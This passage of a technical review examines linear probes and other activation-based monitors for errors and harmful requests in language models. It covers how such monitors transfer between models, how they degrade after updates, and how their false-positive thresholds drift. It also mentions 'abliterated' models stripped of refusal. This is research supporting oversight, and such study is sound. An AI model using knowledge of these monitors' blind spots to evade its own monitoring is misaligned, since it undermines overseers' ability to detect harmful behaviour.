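For example, if a probe correlates with the loss at 0.5 and both correlate with lack of confidence at 0.6, controlling for confidence leaves a correlation of (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.22. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence removed an average of 60% of the probes' correlation with the loss, ranging from 44% to 76% in individual models.

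| Model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 32 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 24 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 32 | 0.31 |

Six Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters had values between 0.21 and 0.28. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't raise the weak models to that level, so the linear probe alone doesn't explain their weak results.

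Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and coordinates, yet the table shows a remaining correlation more than three times as high in Mistral. This is a strong counterexample to the researchers' conclusion that architecture determines whether the signal is readable. The most likely explanation is a difference in training.

The Pythia models offer better evidence that architecture has an effect, because EleutherAI trained all eight sizes on the same data. Only the two sizes with 24 layers and 16 heads lost most of the signal, and a second version of the 1.4B model, trained on data without duplicates, lost it too. But no other size has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count, and the learning rate and batch size also changed with model size. The reported p-value of 0.036 is 1/28, the chance that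 two sizes picked at random from eight would be the two weakest. It is weak evidence unless the researchers chose that configuration before they saw the results.

Checkpoints saved during the training of two Pythia models suggest that training also matters. Early on, the 1B and 1.4B models both reached about 0.31, then lost most of the signal. The 1B model recovered it, but the 1.4B model recovered only briefly and finished at 0.11, even though its text predictions kept improving. Its architecture could evidently carry the signal. The data therefore suggest that the signal depends on the combination of architecture and training, and don't show that architecture alone determines it.

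The practical difference between strong and weak models was also small. When the probe and a confidence score each flagged 20% of tokens, 12% to 15% of all errors were caught by the probe but missed by the confidence score. On the smallest GPT-2 model this share was 14.9%, but flagging tokens at random instead of with the probe would have given 13.0%.

One state may be hard to read in a model even when others are easy to read. Llama 3.2 3B was the weakest model in the table, but its instruction-tuned version has the highest score in *The Confidence Manifold*, where a linear probe separated correct from incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions with an AUROC of 0.97. The probe may use some of the same signal as output confidence, but the overlap is probably small, since output-based scores had AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64 on these questions in the four models compared.

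### Similar structure after refitting

*The Confidence Manifold* also compares the structure of the correctness signal in 11 models from five families. For each model, it fits a probe using only the k directions in which activations vary most closely with the correctness labels. Accuracy peaked at a k between 2 and 8 in every model. For the smallest GPT-2 model, the AUROC was 0.76 with three directions and 0.62 with 32. Within these small subspaces, checking whether an activation was closer to the average activation for correct or incorrect answers worked about as well as a trained probe. In every model with at least 1 billion parameters, the best layer was between 46% and 75% of the way through the network.

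The number of dimensions is less certain than it looks. A probe with more inputs overfits more easily, and TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, so overfitting may partly explain the decline at higher k. An ordinary probe on all coordinates of the smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.80, better than any of the small subspaces. Lee and colleagues also found that five directions captured only part of the hallucination signal in their three models. Interventions give some independent support for a small number. In five models, swapping a k-dimensional part of the activation between correct and incorrect answers had the strongest effect when k was between 1 and 5.

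Two models can have the same kind of structure without encoding the same thing. Within a single model, refitting on other datasets gave a similar low-dimensional signal, but the directions for TruthfulQA and HaluEval were almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.08). Many distinctions that a linear probe can learn may produce a similar low-dimensional signal.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found similar regularity in how models represent harmful requests. The 12 models in the main test were three versions of one small model from each of four families:

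- The base model.
- The instruction-tuned model.
- An "abliterated" model, from which someone had removed the direction that makes it refuse requests.

Fitting on only 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests gave a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a minimum of 0.970. The abliterated models scored within 0.003 of the instruction-tuned ones, so a model can apparently still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after losing much of its ability to refuse.

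Llorente-Saguer refitted the direction and chose the layer again for every model. The 0.982 therefore shows that the procedure worked in all 12 models, but not whether a single direction would. The harmful and harmless prompts may also have been easy to tell apart for reasons other than harmfulness. In the original data, nearly all the harmful requests used for fitting ended in a full stop and nearly all the harmless ones didn't, so punctuation alone gave an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation, but the two groups still came from different datasets and could differ in style.

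A single model can have several usable harm directions. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction on the last token's activations and another on each coordinate's maximum across the request's tokens. These directions were about 73° apart on average, but each had an AUROC above 0.90 on the activations used for the other. Two researchers who pool tokens differently could therefore conclude that their models encode harm in different directions even if the models are identical.

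### Larger models are not always easier to read

*The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes become more accurate as models get larger. Scores rise from 0.80 to 0.84 across its three GPT-2 models, and its eight larger models score between 0.91 and 0.97, with no clear trend among those eight. For example, the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters score 0.93, 0.97 and 0.92. The gap between the GPT-2 models and the larger ones may not come from size, because the GPT-2 models are base models and the larger ones are all instruction-tuned.

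Llorente-Saguer detected harmful requests with AUROCs between 0.98 and 0.99 in Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, leaving almost no room for improvement. Size may matter more for states that are harder to detect, since the AISI researchers found that lies were easier to detect in more capable models.

### When do models share coordinates?

In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes trained on one model performed poorly when applied without refitting to a separately trained model. A probe from the smallest GPT-2 model scored 0.59 on the next larger one, compared with 0.68 for a probe refitted on that model. A probe from the larger model performed at chance on the smaller one. Transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.48 after projection to the same number of dimensions.

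An instruction-tuned model starts with the weights of its base model, so fine-tuning may move the coordinates only a little. Llorente-Saguer applied each base model's harm direction to its instruction-tuned version. The table compares the recall of this direction with that of one fitted on the instruction-tuned model itself, both at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Family | Angle between directions | AUROC, own direction | AUROC, base direction | Recall, own direction | Recall, base direction |
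|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.975 | 0.973 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

Gemma-3 still had a readable harm signal, but its direction differed from the base model's. The base model's direction missed more than four fifths of harmful requests at the stricter threshold, even though an AUROC of 0.922 would look acceptable in many benchmarks.

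Tsatsos (2026) studied larger models and heavier training in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. DeepSeek had distilled its reasoning model R1 into four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. Tsatsos trained harm probes on the base models and applied them unchanged to the distilled models and to ordinary instruction-tuned versions. The harm direction had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

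This matches the two-dimensional example. If the direction had only rotated by an angle θ, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the distance between the groups' average scores, which is still 0.82 at 35°. In the distilled models it kept between 0.88 and 0.98. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, and distillation rotated them by similar amounts, so distillation doesn't seem to have affected the harm direction in particular.

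Part of the signal that survived distillation may be a response to alarming words rather than to harm. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat text-only classifiers by 0.15 to 0.20. On other prompts, the lead was sometimes only 0.03, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### How probes age when a model is updated

Developers also change models after release, often without replacing the probes that monitor them. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four properties on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then froze the probes and updated the models. Some updates quantised the weights, and others fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

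| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The results also depended strongly on which property the probe detected. Across all updates combined, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the probes trained on XSTest. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may explain part of the difference.

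Duan's and Tsatsos's main results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, the dataset for which Duan's probes were most stable. Duan counted six fixed layers equally, whereas Tsatsos picked layers that worked well on the training data, as someone building a real monitor would. Duan's percentages also come from 2,520 combinations of probe and update but only two models, so they're a poor guide to how often probes on other models will fail.

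Most of the lost signal was still present in the updated model but encoded differently. In a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a way to repair the original probe without labels. He ran the same prompts through both models, fitted a linear map A from the new activations to the old ones, and gave the probe Ah instead of h. In the two-dimensional example, A would undo the rotation.

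In a further test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The criterion was lenient, because a probe only had to regain half of its lost AUROC, but probes for personal information returned almost exactly to their original level. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by describing each activation relative to a set of anchors, which are example texts that both versions process.

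An update can also raise a monitor's false-positive rate while barely changing its AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set the thresholds of harm probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds fixed through 16 updates to public models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across the 18 comparisons, and no probe would have counted as out of date under Duan's criteria.

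Shifting every score by the same amount can produce this result. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of these prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the same threshold flags 15% of them, but the AUROC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts also rise by 1.3. The real updates changed the spread of the scores as well as their average.

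In the first phase of the experiment, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. The phases used different kinds of update and different input formats, so the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference. Shire and Kim corrected the false-positive rate in the first phase by resetting the threshold alone. They ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them, which brought the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. This requires no new labels, but the stored prompts have to resemble what users currently send, and a new threshold can't restore a ranking that the update has damaged.

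## Can one detector serve several models, and how much accuracy does that cost?

When a developer replaces one model with another, a detector's recipe, weights and threshold may each carry over or not. The recipe is portable if the same procedure works on the new model after refitting. The weights are portable if they work unchanged, and the threshold is portable if the old cut-off still gives about the same false-positive rate. Most detectors described so far have a portable recipe, but their weights and thresholds may not be portable. In the table, "native probe" means a probe that reads a model's own activation coordinates.

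| Family | What a new model requires | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Output-consistency checks | Only samples of its answers | no |
| Activation-geometry monitors | A new baseline, fitted on ordinary examples | no |
| Native linear probes | A new choice of layer and new weights | yes |

Consistency checks are the easiest detectors to transfer between models because every model produces text. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy have no weights to refit for a new model, but their accuracy still varies between models, as it did in *OpenHalDet*.

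Token probabilities also have a common form across models. Fabrizio and Guy, in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, describe LOS-Net, a small transformer that reads the probabilities of the most likely tokens at each step. It sorts them by size, so differences between the models' vocabularies don't matter. They report that LOS-Net could detect data contamination (test material that a model had already seen in training) in new models without retraining. But probabilities leave out much of what activations contain. In *Beyond Token Probes*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025) compared LOS-Net with ACT-ViT, their own activation-based detector. LOS-Net's AUROC for detecting wrong answers was lower in all nine comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.14.

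Native probes are the hardest to move, since even a rotation of the coordinates can reduce a perfect probe to guessing.

### Describing a text by its angles to shared examples

Tim Bakker and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research avoid native coordinates in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They build on a 2023 method by Luca Moschella and colleagues, which describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor texts. Their version has five steps:

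1. Choose anchors from the training texts, 600 for safety monitoring and 300 for other tasks. Every model processes the same anchors in the same order.
2. For each text, take the activations at the monitored token from all layers and join them into one long vector g. For Llama-3.1-8B, g has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
3. Compute the angle between the text's vector and the vector of each anchor aᵢ:

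   rᵢ(x) = arccos[ g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) ]

4. Fit a logistic regression to these lists of angles, using labelled texts from one model, the source.
5. Freeze the probe and apply it to the angles from another model, the target. The target has to process the anchors once, but nobody has to label anything.

The list has one number per anchor, however many layers or coordinates a model has. Rotating all the activations also leaves the list unchanged, because the angles between them stay the same. Joining all the layers removes the need to match layers between models. But Bakker and Louizos don't rescale the layers, so those with larger activations have more influence on the angle.

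Separately trained models differ by more than a rotation, so the method works only if they arrange texts in similar ways. To test this, Bakker and Louizos hid the identities of 600 anchors and tried to match them between two models using only the angles among the anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% for random matching. For models from different families, the figure was 10% on one dataset and 5% on another, so the arrangements are similar but far from identical.

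### How much accuracy a transferred probe keeps

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and coordinates, so a native probe from one can run on the other. On multiple-choice questions, native probes transferred this way averaged an AUROC of 0.480, with individual results ranging from 0.20 to 0.70. Anchored probes transferred between the same two models averaged 0.940.

The main experiments cover three kinds of task:

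- **Trivia.** The probe predicts which option is correct, just before the model answers.
- **Safety.** Each model responds to prompts from two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat. Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, labels the responses, and the probe predicts these labels from the model's activations.
- **Maths.** The probe reads the first 128 tokens of a model's solution and predicts whether the final answer will be correct.

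Bakker and Louizos used each model in turn as the target, with six models for trivia and safety and four for maths. For each target, they chose the source model whose probe had transferred best to the other available models, so the choice used no labels from the target. The table gives AUROCs, and its trivia results are for the two-option versions of the datasets.

| Dataset | Native, same model | Anchored, same model | Anchored, transferred | Share retained |
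|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 100% |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 | 59% |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 | 81% |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 | 90% |
| MATH-500 | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 | 88% |

The last column compares how far the transferred and same-model anchored probes are above guessing:

share retained = (AUROC transferred − 0.5) / (AUROC same model − 0.5)

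For BeaverTails, this is 0.364/0.449, or 81%. The average share given in the paper's abstract is 85% or more, but that figure is averaged within each kind of task, which hides the lower values for BeaverTails and TruthfulQA. Compared with a native probe, the transferred probe retains slightly less than the table shows, at 0.364/0.465, or 78%, on BeaverTails.

### Why recall falls further than AUROC

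AUROC averages over all false-positive rates, including many far too high for a real monitor. The losses are larger when Bakker and Louizos fix the false-positive rate at 10% and measure recall. In this table, recall is the share of unsafe responses detected in the first two rows and the share of correct solutions detected in the last.

| Dataset | Native, same model | Anchored, same model | Anchored, transferred |
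|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 86.0% | 82.0% | 63.5% |
| Toxic-chat | 68.6% | 65.9% | 53.0% |
| MATH-500 | 40.7% | 49.1% | 38.7% |

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 responses, of which 500 are unsafe. At a false-positive rate of 10%, either anchored probe wrongly flags 950 of the 9,500 safe responses. At the recall measured on BeaverTails, the probe trained on the same model misses 90 unsafe responses and the transferred probe misses about 180, although its AUROC is only 0.085 lower.

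The difference remains after subtracting the 10% recall that guessing would give here. After the move, the detector keeps (63.5 − 10)/(82.0 − 10) = 74% of its recall above guessing on BeaverTails, 77% on Toxic-chat and 73% on MATH-500. In every case, this is lower than the corresponding share of AUROC. A monitor for rare events would need a false-positive rate well below 10%, where the loss could be even larger.

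The safety figures are imprecise. Each BeaverTails test set has 200 responses, and between 2% and 12% of a model's responses were unsafe, so some test sets had only about four unsafe responses. The standard error of the transferred probe's recall on BeaverTails is 10.5 percentage points.

### What the transferred probes may be reading

The trivia results are weaker evidence of error detection than they look. The probe predicts the correct option, and a probe that only detects which option the model is about to choose will usually be right when the model is. In a separate test, anchored probes predicted another model's choice almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.983 and 0.999. Probes also transferred better where the target answered correctly more often, with a rank correlation of 0.976 across 36 combinations of target and dataset.

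The problem is clearest with Llama-3.2-3B, which answered only 55.8% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly. Probes from the other five models averaged 0.464 on it, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on Llama-3.2-3B itself still worked well, so the model did contain the information. The transferred probes may therefore depend on which option the model chose, which helps little when the model chose wrong.

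In the safety task, Llama Guard assigns labels from the text alone, so a single text classifier could do the same job for every model without any transfer. An anchored probe would need much less compute than Llama Guard, but its success on this task doesn't show that probes for hidden states such as deceptive intent would transfer.

The maths task comes closer to error detection because each label describes the model's own solution. But a probe could still do fairly well by recognising hard problems, which tend to be hard for every model.

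### Targets on which transfer fails

Bakker and Louizos also tried models from outside the groups used to choose the source. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the transferred maths probes scored 0.524, or 0.531 with a smaller training set. Anchored probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B scored about 0.785, so its activations contained the signal, but the transferred probes didn't detect it. On trivia, transfer to the same model worked well, averaging 0.944.

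Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS-20B, the only outside model in the maths test, has a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. But they can't separate the effect of this design from that of other differences. The model also reasons before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from the start of an ordinary solution.

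Safety probes also transferred unevenly between models. On Toxic-chat, transferred probes scored 0.876 on OLMo-3-7B, close to the 0.896 scored by a probe trained on that model. On Gemma-3-12B, they scored 0.726, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on that model. Scores fell further when the dataset changed as well as the model. Probes trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on other models' Toxic-chat responses.

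How well a probe transfers also depends on the direction. In a test with Llama models on MMLU, a probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the large model itself. A probe trained on the large model scored 0.505 on the small one. The small model's own probe scored only 0.682, so part of the problem is that the small model represents the correct answer less clearly.

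A developer can't yet predict such failures without labels. Bakker and Louizos measured how similarly two models arrange the anchors, but that similarity had a rank correlation of 0.146 with the transferred AUROC on the safety tasks, and the confidence interval included zero. To find out whether a probe works on the target model, the developer can label some of that model's responses, and a rough check doesn't take many. With 25 correct and 25 incorrect solutions, random guessing would usually give an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66, so a working probe with an AUROC near 0.8 would normally stand out. Measuring recall at a low false-positive rate would take far more labels.

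### Shared networks and learned maps

Relative representations get their common coordinates from a fixed rule. ACT-ViT learns them. Bar-Shalom and colleagues treat the activations of an answer as an image in which layers and tokens form the grid and each activation is a pixel. The method works as follows:

1. Shrink the grid to 8 layers by 100 tokens by keeping the largest value of each coordinate within each block.
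2. Multiply every activation h by a matrix that belongs to the model, called an adapter. With W_M for the adapter of model M, the result z = W_M h has the same length for all models.
3. Pass the grid of z vectors to a vision transformer, a network designed for images, which estimates whether the answer is correct. All models share this network.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues train ACT-ViT on labelled answers from several models at once. To add a model, they freeze the shared network and train a new adapter on labelled answers from that model. The shared network can therefore be reused, but the detector doesn't work on a new model without labels.

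ACT-ViT was tested on Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with five datasets each. After training on two of the models, ACT-ViT with a new adapter outperformed the best ordinary probe on the third in 13 of 15 cases. The table averages the published AUROCs over all 15 cases.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best probe on one layer and one token | 0.826 |
| ACT-ViT, trained only on the target model and dataset | 0.844 |
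| ACT-ViT, shared network from two other models and a new adapter | 0.847 |
| ACT-ViT, trained on all three models | 0.855 |

Sharing the network did not reduce accuracy on average, but it improved it very little. The version with a new adapter scored only 0.003 higher than the same design trained on the target model alone, so most of its lead over the probe comes from using a more powerful detector. These tests had 10,000 labelled answers per dataset for training and validation. Training on other models should help most when labels are scarce, but the test with few labels used models that the network had already been trained on. In one such case, ACT-ViT needed 1,000 labelled answers from a new dataset to beat a probe trained on 10,000, but a new model might need more.

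Some of what the network learns may concern the questions more than the models, since the two training models had answered questions from the same five datasets as the target. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports new runs of ACT-ViT within single models, using several answers to each question. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.854 over all answers but 0.785 when only answers to the same question were compared. Part of the usual score therefore comes from telling hard questions from easy ones. The same questions are often hard for different models, so this part could carry over to a new model even if the models encoded correctness in unrelated ways.

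A third approach is to learn a map from one model's activations to another's. With h_A(x) and h_B(x) for two models' activations on the same text, the simplest version finds the matrix T that minimises

Σ ‖T h_B(x) − h_A(x)‖²

over many texts. A probe w from model A can then score model B by w·(T h_B). This equals (Tᵀw)·h_B, so the map in effect produces a native probe for B without labels for the state. Duan repaired outdated probes in this way, but between two versions of the same model.

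A full map between two models with 4,096 coordinates each has nearly 17 million weights, and if there are fewer texts than coordinates, many different maps fit equally well. Bakker and Louizos cite 2025 work by Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues that learns such maps between models. Those maps transfer interventions, which change a model's behaviour, so their success doesn't show how much accuracy a detector would lose. Each map also works only from one model to one other, so moving probes freely among six models would take 30 maps. ACT-ViT would need six adapters, and the anchor method would need one pass over the anchors per model.

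### Is the loss unavoidable?

A probe transferred from another model can match a native probe, which is trained on the target model with its own labels. On MATH-500, the anchored transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.780 and the native probe 0.779. On MMLU, the transferred probe was ahead by 0.014. When Bakker and Louizos moved from MATH to the easier problems of GSM8K, the anchored probe scored 0.705 despite also changing models, while the native probe scored 0.630 on the same model.

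These native probes weren't the best possible, however, because each read a single layer at a fixed depth, while the anchored probes used every layer. Reading all layers raised the native score on MMLU only from 0.948 to at most 0.952, so the number of layers doesn't explain the whole difference there. Input size may explain more, because a native probe has to fit thousands of weights to about 470 MMLU training examples, while an anchored probe fits 300. Anchoring may therefore help for the same reason as other compact inputs, such as internal variance.

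Anchored probes also lost less accuracy after fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B, native safety probes lost 0.048 to 0.081 in AUROC, while anchored probes that combined six layers lost at most 0.012. But anchored probes on single layers lost 0.065 to 0.130, more than the native ones. On this model, the advantage seems to come from combining layers and not from the anchors alone.

The clearest measure of how much performance a probe loses when moved between models is the gap between two anchored probes, one trained on the target model and one on another model. The gap varied by dataset, from zero on MMLU to 0.038 on MATH-500 and 0.085 on BeaverTails. Developers can also avoid moving the probe by running every other model's text through one fixed model, as in the cross-model probe for self-consistent errors. This requires an extra model run and loses any information that exists only in the original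 activations.

### Moving the threshold

A transferred probe with a good AUROC can still have the wrong threshold for the target model. The recall figures above don't test this, because Bakker and Louizos set the threshold using each target's own test scores, so that the false-positive rate is exactly 10%. Bar-Shalom and colleagues don't test it either, because they compare detectors only by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

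Indirect evidence suggests that old thresholds would often fail. Before fitting a probe, Bakker and Louizos standardise each angle by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. When they moved small neural networks between models using the source model's averages, the AUROCs were 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat. Using averages from the target model's own anchors raised them to 0.765 and 0.780, so the typical angles must differ between models.

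Linear probes hardly changed in AUROC under the same test, but that doesn't make their thresholds safe. If the angle to anchor i is larger by cᵢ in the target for every text, a linear probe with weights wᵢ and standard deviations σᵢ adds the same amount to every score:

shift = Σ wᵢcᵢ / σᵢ

The AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate changes, much as Shire and Kim found between versions of one model.

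A threshold for a consistency check also may not suit every model. Low semantic entropy is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the model repeats its mistakes. Pacchiardi and colleagues' lie detector, which also uses only outputs, needed different thresholds in different settings.

Min and colleagues fitted a new baseline and threshold for each model when they tested LCF, an activation-geometry monitor, so their results cover only the method's use across models, not the reuse of a fitted monitor. Even with this refitting, LCF blocked more clean prompts than intended. Reusing one model's baseline on another would save little, since a new baseline can be fitted on ordinary prompts without labels for the state. Developers can also reset a probe's threshold using texts known to be harmless, as Shire and Kim did, but a strict false-positive limit requires many such texts. With 300 harmless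 texts, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the three highest scores.
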